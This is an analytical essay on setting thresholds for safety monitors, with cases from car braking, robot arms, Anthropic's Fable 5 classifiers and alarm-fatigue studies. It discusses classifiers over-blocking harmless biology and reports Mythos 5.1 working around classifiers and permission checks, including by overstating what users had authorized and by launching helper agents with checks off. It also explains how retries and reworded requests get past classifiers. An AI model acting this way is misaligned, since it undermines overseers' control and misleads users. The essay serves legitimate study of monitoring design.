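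The cost of a false alarm may also rise with the number of false alarms. Suppose the first costs 1, the next one after 2,500 costs 2, and the next one after 5,000 costs 3. In the two-curve model at 1,000 to one, the best threshold then rises from 1.50 to 1.80. False alarms drop from about 6,700 to 3,600, while recall falls only from 93% to 89%. Defenders of a conservative threshold could fairly say that most of their caution remains, but less would remain if the cost rose suddenly. For example, if a reviewer has time for only 50 alarms a day, the 51st may displace a correct one, and its cost then includes part of the cost of a miss.

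Finally, adding the harms together doesn't show who bears them. Automatic emergency braking is a monitor that applies a car's brakes when its sensors indicate an imminent collision. If the car fails to brake, people may blame the manufacturer, which chose the threshold. If it brakes unnecessarily, it frightens the driver, and the driver behind may crash into it.

Owners of two Honda models complained about such braking to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) counts 475 reports, three of which allege a crash. Honda suggested that some customers might not have understood the system. Many owners said dealers couldn't reproduce the problem or told them it was normal.

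In medicine, the threshold can reflect the preferences of the person who bears the harm. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm of treatment by the weight the patient gives it, so a patient who minds bleeding twice as much needs twice the probability of disease before treatment is worthwhile. A car maker usually sets one threshold for every driver. Defenders can rightly point out that a driver who chose the threshold might give too little weight to pedestrians, who benefit from a low one and have no say either. The rule can't settle whose preferences should set the threshold, because it contains only the sum of the costs.

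### Premise 2: acting on an alarm is harmless and averts the danger

In May 2026 Hyundai decided to recall 421,078 vehicles in the United States because they might brake suddenly and too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), the company attributes the problem to camera software that was "conservatively tuned" to detect frontal crashes. Hyundai had received 376 reports by the time it decided on the recall. In four of them, a following vehicle ran into the Hyundai, allegedly causing four injuries. Dealers will install software tuned to brake when a driver would expect it. Transport Canada, which announced a recall for the same fault, warns that braking when there is no risk of a collision could increase the risk of a crash.

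A larger investigation, of Honda's CR-V and Accord, covered about 3 million vehicles and 2,876 consumer complaints (Carrier Management, 2024). NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) lists 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related to unneeded braking. For heavy trucks, Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes an investigation of Freightliner and Western Star vehicles in which 24 reports involved a crash and one involved a death.

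False alarms can come from a faulty score as well as a low threshold. Land Line's article is mainly about a vehicle recall by the truck maker Paccar. The software used a radar position further to the left than the actual one, so it classified objects in the next lane as obstacles. A higher threshold would at best prevent some of these false alarms without correcting the score.

Defenders have two replies. The first is that emergency braking saves far more people than it hurts. In NHTSA's November 2026 press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the head of the agency says that it "prevents countless crashes". In the same release, the agency proposes giving car makers two more years to meet a stricter standard and asks the public for data on false braking and its risks. The complaint files can't show whether braking saves more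 people than it hurts, because they contain unproven allegations, probably omit many incidents, and don't count the crashes that the brakes prevented. Hyundai's filing also doesn't estimate how many crashes the retuned software will fail to prevent.

The other reply is that much false braking does no damage. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closes an investigation of 695,000 Teslas that sometimes slowed for no visible reason. They typically lost 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds, and the agency identified no collisions. It cited a "low demonstrated hazard", but cautioned that closing the case does not mean it found the cars free of defects. But these cars slowed under cruise control or Autopilot, and the agency treats such slowing as separate from emergency braking.

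So the files don't show that car makers set their thresholds too low overall, but they do show that a false alarm can end in a crash, which limits the argument from catastrophe. Suppose one false alarm in 1,000 causes an accident as bad as the one the monitor exists to prevent. A miss is then at most 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, however bad the accident is, because the expected harm of a false alarm rises with it. Treating the accident as infinitely bad would therefore no longer push the threshold to zero.

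#### When the response averts only part of the harm

The original rule assumes that an alarm removes the danger completely. Suppose instead that the response averts a share *e* of the harm, and costs C_false whether or not the danger is real. Acting has an expected cost of C_false + *p* × (1 − *e*) × C_miss, and doing nothing still costs *p* × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

*p* > C_false / (*e* × C_miss)

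Djulbegovic and colleagues reach the same formula for medicine, where the threshold is the harm of the treatment divided by the product of its efficacy and the harm of the disease.

At 1,000 to one, a fully effective response gives a threshold of 0.1%. If the response averts half of the harm, the threshold is 0.2%, and the average event in the earlier example no longer raises an alarm. If it averts a tenth, the threshold is 1%. If responding loses more than it saves, the threshold is above 100%, so it's better to do nothing even when danger is certain.

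#### What alarms achieved for simulated robots

Researchers usually can't tell what an alarm averted, because they can't see what would have happened without it. In a simulation, they can go back and find out. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues did this in *RESCUE* (2026) with robot arms that move objects, controlled by models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

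During each attempt at a task, they saved the complete state of the simulation every eight or ten steps. From these saved states, they ran the attempt forward several times, either letting the arm continue or first making it follow a fixed recovery routine: freeze, put down anything it is holding and pull back. From 1,562 attempts, 262 of which failed, they produced 128,340 alternative continuations.

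A moment counts as recoverable if some available response gives at least a 50% chance of finishing the task in the time left. One of the two control models, OpenVLA-OFT, failed 66 times on the harder tasks. Only 14 of those failures contained a recoverable moment if the arm carried on, and 34 did if it could also use the recovery routine. In the other 32, neither response would have met the 50% standard at any saved moment. But for a deliberately weakened version of the same model, the routine reduced the number of failures with a recoverable moment from 51 to 41, out of 87.

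Many alarms also came too late. In the 14 failures that were recoverable by carrying on, the last moment when this could still have worked came at a median of step 44 out of 220. When the monitors raised alarms in these failures, every monitor tested did so after that moment more than half the time. This is weak evidence against the monitors, because an alarm at a random step would also have been too late in about 73% of recoverable failures. Still, most of these alarms came too late for the attempt to be saved by carrying on.

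Restarting can't rescue an attempt either, but it can save time. The researchers measured the value of restarting as the change in expected cost per completed task, compared with never intervening. A reset costs 1, and the time for a typical successful attempt costs 0.1.

The simplest monitor counts how long the arm has gone without moving more than a centimetre between checks. Its threshold was meant to produce false alarms on 5% of successful attempts. The monitor caught 88% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, on average at step 133, so each catch saved about 87 steps and reduced the cost by about 0.09. Each false alarm added about 1.24, the cost of a reset and a new attempt minus the cost of the steps the stopped attempt still needed. One false alarm therefore cancelled the savings from about 14 catches. With 14% of attempts failing, the monitor would break even at a false-alarm rate of 1.0%. Its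 actual rate was 7.25%, which raised the cost per completed task from 0.30 to 0.38. Even a detector that recognized every failing attempt at the first step would break even at only about 3%.

A more sophisticated monitor, which reads the control model's internal activations, ranked failures above successes well. But a threshold meant to give a 5% false alarm rate gave an average of 26.5% on tasks the monitor hadn't seen, and added about half a reset per completed task.

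Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues examined 15 combinations of monitor and test set and found no clear evidence in any of them that using the monitor had a lower cost than never intervening. The usual measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 verdicts on the same combinations. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimize cost directly, the resulting thresholds raised no alarms in the test for five of eight pairings of monitor and response.

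Defenders of conservative thresholds can reply that these monitors' misses did no serious harm. All 262 failures were timeouts, in which the arm ran out of steps and nobody was hurt. The researchers also assumed the costs rather than measuring them in a factory.

If their formula also counted damage, the simplest monitor would break even despite its false alarms once stopping a failing attempt prevented damage worth about 0.6 resets. For a robot that might crush a hand, the prevented damage would easily exceed that amount, but the alarm would have to come before the damage, and step 133 may be too late.

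Some of the study's results also support a conservative threshold. Sending alarms to the recovery routine instead of a reset cut the monitors' excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13. On the weakened control models, which failed more often, the monitor that reads activations had a lower cost than never intervening in three of six tests. *RESCUE* therefore gives strong evidence that a designer can't choose a threshold without knowing what an alarm will trigger, but only weak evidence against a conservative threshold where a miss is catastrophic.

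### Premise 3: the scores are probabilities

The rule applies to a probability, but a monitor produces a score. The score equals the probability only if the monitor is calibrated, meaning that 30% of the events it scores at 0.3 are dangerous, and likewise for every other score.

The invented coding monitor from the first section is badly calibrated. Lowering its threshold from 0.8 to 0.3 added 30 correct alarms and 475 false ones, so only 6% of the commands scoring between those values were dangerous. If the scores had been calibrated, at least 30% would have been. If the monitor's owner thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the rule gives a threshold of 20%. The owner therefore sets the monitor to 0.2, and all 505 of these commands raise alarms. Counting each false alarm as one unit of harm, catching the 30 dangerous commands prevents 120 units, but the false alarms add 475.

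Scores that are too low cause the opposite error. If an overconfident monitor scores a disguised attack at 0.0001 when its real probability is 1%, it won't raise an alarm even with the threshold at 0.001.

Conservative thresholds depend on the probabilities that are hardest to check. To check whether events that score 0.001 are dangerous one time in 1,000, someone would have to label thousands of them. If 10 of 10,000 turned out to be dangerous, the true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%.

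Training data can distort the scores further. A monitor trained on equal numbers of dangerous and harmless examples gives a score of about 0.5 to an event that offers no evidence either way. If one event in 1,000 is dangerous, the correct probability for that event is 0.1%, and a score of 0.99 from the same monitor corresponds to a probability of only about 9%. Someone who knows the base rates in training and in use can easily correct the scores. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and then calculating the best decision from the probabilities, because rebalancing the examples has little effect on some standard learning methods.

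Defenders can reply that engineers know how to repair calibration. Sayin, Zoppi and colleagues, in *Bringing Machine Learning Classifiers Into Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, conclude that calibrating a classifier and letting it abstain when in doubt gives a robust measure of confidence. A designer can also avoid probabilities by testing thresholds on recorded data and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. This works only while new data resemble the recordings. A threshold can transfer badly to new tasks, as it did for the robot monitor whose false alarms rose from 5% to 26.5%.

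Under the rule, unreliable scores alone don't justify setting the threshold even lower. If an event's probability of danger is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2%, the expected harm from staying silent is the same as if the probability were known to be 0.1%. Doubt about the scores justifies a lower threshold only if they are too low on average.

A designer can also count the same caution twice. Skurka and colleagues' monitor already has caution built into its score, so a designer who compares that score with a threshold calculated from the costs will get more false alarms than the costs justify.

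### Premise 4: people respond to the hundredth alarm as they did to the first

So far, we have assumed that every correct alarm leads to a response. But when a person must read the alarm and act on it, the share of danger averted is recall multiplied by the chance that the person acts. The argument for a low threshold treats that chance as constant.

In the two-curve model, raising recall from 90% to 99% increases the number of alarms in 100,000 checks from about 4,400 to 25,100. If the extra false alarms make people 9% less likely to act on a correct one, that cancels the gain in recall. If the drop is larger, more danger gets through than before. Whether people's responses decline that much is an empirical question, which researchers have studied longest in hospitals and aviation.

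Defenders can answer that the monitor should act without waiting for a person. Repeated false alarms don't weaken an emergency brake's response, and auto mode returns most blocked commands to the agent without asking the user. Automation solves the problem of people ignoring alarms, though they can still switch off a monitor that annoys them. It can also remove the person who would have recognized a false alarm. The Tesla drivers, for example, typically pressed the accelerator when their cars slowed for no reason.

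## What false alarms cost in lost service, and how to limit it

When a monitor acts without waiting for a person, its response to a false alarm can interrupt legitimate work. Availability is the share of legitimate work that is not blocked, stopped or downgraded.

Suppose an agent's session consists of 100 harmless steps, and its monitor has an independent 0.4% chance of raising a false alarm on each one. How much service is lost then depends almost entirely on how the system responds to an alarm.

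| Response to an alarm | Average loss in a harmless session | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Log a warning | None | 100% |
| Block the step and let the agent try again | 0.4 retries | 99.6% of steps |
| Send that one step to a weaker model | 0.4 steps downgraded | 99.6% of steps |
| Send the rest of the session to a weaker model | 18 steps downgraded | 82% of steps |
| Stop the session | 18 steps never done | 82% of steps, 67% of sessions |

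After a false alarm, handing the rest of the session to a weaker model loses less value than stopping. If the weaker model's work is worth 90% as much, the handoff loses about 2% of the session's value, while stopping loses 18%. Stopping loses even more if a half-finished job is worthless, because a third of sessions never reach the end. Switching models for one step instead of the rest of the session reduces the number of steps the weaker model handles by a factor of about 45, with no change to the monitor.

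### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its classifiers screened for requests about computer security, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities. Flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user saw a notice. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests but would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. The company didn't immediately answer his request for figures on refusals.

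That average includes correct alarms, and it doesn't show how unevenly the alarms are distributed. If 4% of sessions were about biology, and the classifiers interrupted all of those and no others, the average would be 4%, but biologists couldn't use the model for their work.

Users soon reported that harmless requests had triggered the classifiers. Claburn cites an immunologist who found that the word "cancer" was enough, and another user who couldn't get help editing an application security architect's résumé. Mike Famulare, a disease modeller at the Gates Foundation, got a fallback on the first turn of nearly every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after the launch. Silicon Canals reports that asking what a prion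 is also triggered a downgrade.

The classifiers read more than the latest message, which makes the "hello!" case less strange. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that they also check saved memory, web results, files and content from connected apps, so text the user never typed can trigger them. Famulare had ruled out files and tool results, which leaves saved memory as one possible cause.

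*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a more systematic test. An anonymous tester gave Fable 5 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects. The classifiers blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. They blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes that the classifiers had blocked for Fable 5.

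The overall rate of 36% depends on how many biology questions the tester chose, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary use. The test is also weak evidence for the tester's claim that the classifiers blocked school biology more often than virology. If both subjects had the same true block rate, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. But the test is good evidence that the classifiers blocked most school biology, since blocking all 15 questions would be unlikely if the true rate were below about 82%.

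Most of those blocks were deliberate, because Anthropic had chosen to launch with almost all biology blocked. Nobody had chosen to block "hello!".

### What the revisions changed

The first revision to Fable 5's safeguards after launch made false alarms more common. On 12 June the US government put export controls on the model after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past its computer-security safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging more often, though Anthropic didn't say how much more.

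A miss that, by Anthropic's account, gave attackers nothing new had made the model unavailable for 19 days, until 1 July. Designers therefore need to consider service lost through misses as well as through false alarms.

The biology update of 7 August reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. A designer could get a reduction like that in three ways, which have very different effects on safety. The first is to raise the threshold. In the earlier model with two normal curves of scores, a monitor at 99% recall raises false alarms on 25% of harmless events. Raising the threshold until that rate falls by 85%, to 3.75%, would reduce recall to 89%, so the monitor would miss 11 times as many dangerous events. The second is to use a better classifier, which could make the same reduction and keep 99% recall if it moved the means of the two curves 4.1 standard deviations apart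 instead of 3. The third is to change the rules so that much of what the monitor used to block no longer counts as dangerous.

Anthropic credits the 85% drop in fallbacks to new rules and retraining. It gives no figure for recall, saying only that it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. That presumably rules out a collapse in recall, but recall could still have fallen from 99% to 90%. The 85% drop doesn't show whether recall fell, either. If 10 of every 1,000 earlier fallbacks were for dangerous requests, the 150 that remained could include all 10 or only five.

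In August, the 85% figure was the reduction in all biology-related fallbacks, but in September Anthropic described it as the reduction for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both descriptions can be right only if nearly all the fallbacks came from such requests or if the other fallbacks fell by about as much. For example, if 800 of every 1,000 fallbacks came from such requests, an 85% cut in those, with the other 200 unchanged, would leave 320 fallbacks, a total reduction of 68%.

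Anthropic did publish recall for computer security, where it reported about 60% fewer interventions per session in September. Its *System Card* (2026), released with Fable 5.1, charts the share of harmful examples that the classifiers flagged and describes the test as fully saturated, meaning the new model's score is at or near the maximum. This is reassuring about plainly harmful requests. But Anthropic built both the test and the classifiers, and if a classifier gets nearly everything right on a test, the test can't show how much recall the classifier loses on harder cases.

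Disguised requests need a different test. Anthropic uses one in which an automated attacker can call the protected model 400 times, learns which calls the classifiers block, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. The company reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, its term for an easily found technique that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities.

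The September documents also let us partly separate the effect of new rules, which now allow searches for vulnerabilities, from the effect of better classification. Anthropic had already listed secure coding and repairs to known flaws as benign after Fable 5's return in July, and Fable 5.1 blocks significantly fewer purely defensive sessions than Fable 5 did. Since such work was permitted before and after the rules changed, fewer blocks mean fewer false alarms. Another language model decided which sessions were purely defensive, so the comparison includes its mistakes. Anthropic also gives its revised policy some of the credit, perhaps because a classifier that no longer has to catch all searches for vulnerabilities can more easily avoid blocking related work.

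None of these documents attributes an improvement to a higher threshold. Fable 5.1's security classifiers still trigger more often than Opus 5's, and Anthropic says it chose a "wider safety margin" because the new model is more capable. The company can adjust that margin, and changing a threshold takes far less time than retraining a classifier. A threshold change might explain why "What is protein?" got a normal answer within days of the launch, two months before the retrained classifier arrived, but a quick exception for common questions would have had the same effect.

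### Launching cautiously or waiting

Anthropic expected the launch settings to frustrate biologists. It replies to critics that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for "weeks or months" while it improved the classifiers.

The biology update came 59 days after the launch, so waiting for it would have delayed Fable 5 by about two months for everyone. A biologist whose request fell back to Opus 4.8 was no worse off than if Fable 5 had stayed unreleased, because Opus would then have been the best Claude model on general sale. If fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the classifiers, more than 95% ran on a better model early, and most of the rest ran on the model they would have had anyway.

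I find no critic quoted in the coverage who answers that comparison directly.

Critics also have other objections. Silicon Canals points out that Anthropic had marketed Fable 5 as state of the art for scientific research. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined the company, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* warns that the public may not get the advertised benchmark scores, because some prompts go to the weaker model. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, the founder of a company that routes requests between models says his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions, and availability figures would not include customers lost this way.

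The comparison with a delayed launch justifies using a crude classifier until a better one is ready, but it doesn't show that the crude classifier's threshold was right.

Anthropic has a separate argument for a safety margin, based on attackers. Suppose that a dangerous request scores 0.9, and that an attacker rewords it to score 0.6. A threshold of 0.8 would miss the reworded request, but a threshold of 0.5 would catch it. The margin between the two thresholds therefore catches small jailbreaks. This is a good reason to block requests that resemble disguised attacks. If a question about giraffes falls inside the margin, the fault is in the rules or the score, because the question doesn't resemble a disguised attack.

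### The hidden safeguards

Fable 5 launched with one restriction that users couldn't see. When the system detected work on developing advanced language models, such as building training infrastructure, it was designed to give a weaker answer. The planned methods Claburn lists include altering the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activations. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations produced 0.1% of the traffic, the system would weaken about 30% of their answers.

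Goldman (2026) collected reactions to the policy in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the view that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while weakening it for others. Anthropic apologized the day after the launch and made the restriction visible, so flagged requests fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice.

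A statement reproduced by Willison (2026) explains the reason for hiding the safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it must be robust, which takes time to achieve. An invisible one can be narrower, with "very few false positives". Anthropic also told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

Hiding interventions could plausibly reduce false alarms. Suppose each rewording of a forbidden request has a 5% chance of getting past the classifier. A user who sees a notice after every failure can keep trying, with a 64% chance of getting a full-strength answer within 20 attempts. If the system hides its interventions, the same user has 20 answers and must work out which, if any, are full-strength. To stop a user who sees notices, the designer has to lower the threshold until rewording rarely works, which also flags more harmless requests.

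But Anthropic gave no false-positive rate for either version, and the 0.03% is only a forecast of how often the safeguard would act, rightly or wrongly. Outsiders could hardly have checked, because people can't report a false alarm they don't know about. Complaints would be rare even if the classifier were often wrong.

A hidden false alarm also does more harm than a visible one. Without a notice, a researcher may spend a week building on a bad answer instead of taking the question to another model. If a hidden false alarm does ten times as much harm, hiding the safeguard reduces the total harm from false alarms only if it prevents more than nine out of ten of them.

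### Falling back to a weaker model

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing their scores gives an estimate of how much the safeguards reduce performance when fallback is in place. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, with Opus models completing the tasks on which the classifiers intervened. Some of the five-point gap may be due to chance. The gap would presumably be larger without fallback, since every interrupted task would score zero.

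The harm from a fallback also depends on how much better the main model is than the fallback model. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5 scored 24.7% and Opus 5 scored 29.0%, a difference within the margin of error, so a researcher switched from Fable 5 to Opus 5 would have lost little on average. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on the same benchmark, so switching to Opus 5 now loses nearly half of the score. A false-positive rate that was tolerable for Fable 5 may therefore be too high for Fable 5.1, even if the classifier hasn't changed.

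Fallback works less smoothly in practice than in the table at the start of this section. After a switch, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back, which may trigger the classifier again because the flagged message is still in the conversation. Some false alarms also cost money. To discourage coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for certain blocked requests, including those its biology classifiers stop before any answer appears. It says false positives are rarest in the categories where it charges.

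Developers who reach the model through their own software get no automatic fallback unless they set it up. Without it, according to Anthropic's documentation, a refusal arrives with the status code for success, an empty answer and a field that gives the category. A program that checks only the status code could treat the refusal as a finished job. In the test with exam questions, which ran through Claude Code, each block appeared as an error. The tester warned that one such error in a helper agent can halt the session that started the agent.

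Falling back to a weaker model is safe only if that model can't do the dangerous thing either, which is why Opus 5 has its own classifiers. As weaker models improve, designers will have fewer safe models to fall back to.

### Denying one step and carrying on

When auto mode blocks a command, it gives the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. An agent blocked from deleting branches on a shared server could delete only the user's local copies, or leave the branches alone and finish the rest of the task.

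Roughly one in ten of Gusto's sessions since mid-May 2026 contained a denial and would have ended early if every denial stopped the session. At 0.4% per command, false alarms alone could produce that figure if each harmless session had 26 checked commands. Vorwerck doesn't report how long the sessions were or what the agents did after a denial, so the figure shows how often Gusto needed to let sessions continue but not how well that worked.

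Whether a false alarm stops the agent depends on whether its next attempts succeed, because three denials in a row stop it and a second attempt often resembles the first. If each new attempt after a false alarm has a 10% chance of triggering another, one false alarm in 100 stops the agent, and about one 100-step session in 250 stops. If the chance is 50%, one false alarm in four stops the agent, and about one session in ten stops.

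The limit of 20 denials per session does not depend on the session's length. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. If an agent like that issued a checked command every ten seconds, it would trigger about ten false alarms in those seven hours and would rarely reach the limit. In 14 hours, it would reach the limit more than half the time without doing anything wrong, and with no user available, the process would end. Limiting the rate of denials instead of the total would avoid this.

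Retries help a misbehaving agent too. At the 83% recall that Anthropic measured, an agent that tries three versions of a dangerous command has a 43% chance of getting at least one through, if the classifier's errors are independent. The errors are probably not independent, which lowers the chance, but the agent can also learn what to change from the reasons given with each denial.

Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These cases, together with a few in which it launched helper agents with the checks switched off, made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions. But most completions presumably involve no denial, so the share of denials that led to a workaround could be much higher.

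### Appeals

An appeal lets someone with more information overrule the monitor. Auto mode offers a simple form of appeal by prompting the user after repeated denials, who knows whether the shared branches were meant to be deleted.

Fable 5 has a "Send feedback" option. Anthropic uses the reports to improve its safeguards but doesn't promise to decide on the request itself, so feedback won't help a student whose homework is due tomorrow. An appeal process would need reviewers who could answer quickly and detect lies, since attackers could appeal too.

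People complain when a classifier blocks something harmless, but attackers don't report the harmful requests it misses. So a company that adjusts its classifiers in response to complaints will tend to lower their recall unless it tests for misses separately.

### Another threshold for verified users

A criminal and a security tester working under contract may ask for exactly the same exploit. Anthropic acknowledges that the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorization. No threshold can separate identical requests, so telling them apart requires other information, such as a check of the user's identity and employer.

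Verifying users changes the base rate of dangerous requests. In the two-curve model, the best threshold was 1.50 when one request in 1,000 was dangerous and a miss was 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If danger is 100 times rarer among verified users, at one request in 100,000, and a miss is still 1,000 times as bad, the best threshold for them is about 3.04.

| Per 100,000 requests | General public | Verified users |
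|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1.50 | 3.04 |
| Recall | 93% | 49% |
| False alarms | 6,670 | 120 |
| Dangerous requests | 100 | 1 |
| Expected misses | 7 | 0.5 |

Verified users get about one false alarm for every 55 that the public gets. The monitor catches only half of the danger among verified users, but it misses less in total than it does among the public because verified users pose so little danger.

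Anthropic runs two programmes of this kind. One gives security professionals certain Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards and should soon include Mythos models. The other gives life scientists access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research. Both programmes change the rules about what is allowed as well as the threshold. For Opus 5, Anthropic also uses "account trust signals", which don't require users to apply but presumably put new accounts at a disadvantage, even when their owners are harmless.

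The calculation fails if attackers get verified as easily as everyone else. Suppose verified users make 1% of all requests and 1% of the dangerous ones. The base rate is then the same inside the programme as outside it, and the higher threshold misses 51 dangerous requests in every 100,000 instead of 7. Attackers have a strong reason to apply for verification or steal a verified account. Each miss may also do more harm, because verified users can use more dangerous abilities.

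Strict checks that keep attackers out also exclude legitimate users. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of US organizations could use it, and the life-science programme had just enrolled its first participants. Verification also does little for a student who has a question about proteins but no laboratory to vouch for them. That student needs a classifier that correctly labels the question as harmless.

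## How false alarms change the people who receive them

A programmer loses a little time to each false alarm, and after enough of them may also respond differently to correct alarms. Researchers use four terms for what changes, and people often use them interchangeably.

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency of people who have received many false alarms to expect that the next one will be false too. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), which examines air-traffic alerts over West Africa, credits the idea to the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. The expectation may be accurate. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, about 83% of auto mode's blocks are wrong, so a programmer who assumes that a block is probably wrong is correct.

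*Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* describes alarm fatigue as desensitization caused by too many alarms. Correct alarms about trivial events add to it, so a monitor that correctly reported every minor event would fatigue people who had no reason to doubt it. If a monitor raised only one alarm a month and was almost always wrong, people would stop believing it but would not become fatigued.

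The engineer Joachim Meyer introduced the distinction between two behaviors, compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is carrying on without extra precautions while the monitor is silent. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, explains that an ideal user's compliance would depend only on precision, and their reliance only on how often silence is correct.

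With its threshold at 0.3, the invented coding monitor from the first section stays silent on 9,415 commands, of which 10 are dangerous. Its silence is therefore correct 99.9% of the time, while 85% of its alarms are false. An ideal user would doubt the alarms and trust the silence completely. Much of the appeal of a conservative threshold is that users can stop worrying when there is no alarm, in return for putting up with many false ones. Users lose part of that benefit if false alarms also make them distrust silence.

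### Laboratory experiments

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students track a moving target with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. The students had to press a key when the gauge's value left a safe range, which it did in 40 of the 80 half-minute trials.

A quarter of the students worked without help, and the rest heard a spoken alert. One version of the alert was always right. A false-alarm-prone version caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 normal trials, so 56% of its alarms were correct. A miss-prone version never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

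| Alert | Time to respond when a correct alarm sounded | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 s (no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Always right | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Miss-prone | 0.37 s | 2.61 |
| False-alarm-prone | 1.69 s | 2.04 |

The last column shows how well the students distinguished failures from normal readings (higher is better). Students whose alert was prone to false alarms did worse than students with no alert, and they took about four times as long to respond to a correct alarm as students whose alert was always right.

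Lower compliance in this experiment mostly meant responding more slowly, not ignoring the alarms. Participants still reported a failure after 93% of the correct alarms, apparently because they checked the gauge before answering. They also reported a failure after 35% of the false alarms, so their checking was far from perfect.

The false-alarm-prone alert never missed a failure, so students could safely ignore the gauge when they heard no alarm. Dixon and colleagues measured how well the students tracked the target in the seconds before any alarm or failure. The average error was 243 with the false-alarm-prone alert, compared with roughly 100 to 130 with a perfect alert or no alert. The students were evidently looking at the gauge when they didn't need to, so Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance.

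Students may also have looked at the gauge in advance to be ready to judge an alarm, because the alert sounded in 72 of the 80 trials and they could expect one within seconds. Dixon and colleagues thought the slow responses counted against this explanation but did not rule it out. Few real monitors sound in 90% of the periods they cover. The students with the miss-prone alert also tracked badly, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

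Wiczorek and colleagues tested a monitor that produced both false alarms and misses. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred pictures of nine digits. In trials with cues, a red cue before the picture indicated that the 3 was present, and a green cue indicated that it was absent. The researchers measured reliance by how much more reluctant the students were to report a 3 after a green cue than in trials without cues.

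The students relied on the green cues when 95% of the red cues were correct, but showed no reliance on them when only 75% of the red cues were correct, even though the green cues were right 90% of the time in both conditions. Making the green cues less accurate had no detectable effect on how students responded to the red ones.

These students learned after every picture whether they had been right, so false alarms and misses were equally visible. That counts against a common explanation for this asymmetry, that people notice false alarms more than misses. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing a threat, and may stop trusting the absence of an alarm whenever anything lowers their confidence in the system.

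The students would also have done better if they had always obeyed the cues, because they overruled correct ones too often. With the more accurate cues, always obeying would have given a sensitivity of 3.03, while the students reached 2.05 in their first block of trials with cues and 2.39 in the second.

At least one experiment found no loss of reliance. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots performed a tracking task similar to flying while a display warned them of nearby traffic. As the display became more prone to false alerts, the pilots complied less but their tracking improved, as we would expect if they trusted silence more as misses became rarer. The laboratory evidence that false alarms lower compliance is therefore stronger than the evidence that they lower reliance.

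### Is there a minimum reliability?

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined 35 comparisons from 16 experiments to estimate how reliable an aid must be before it helps. They scored each comparison by whether people did significantly better or worse with the aid than without it, then fitted a line to the scores. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 70% (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%), and an aid below that level was more likely to hurt than to help.

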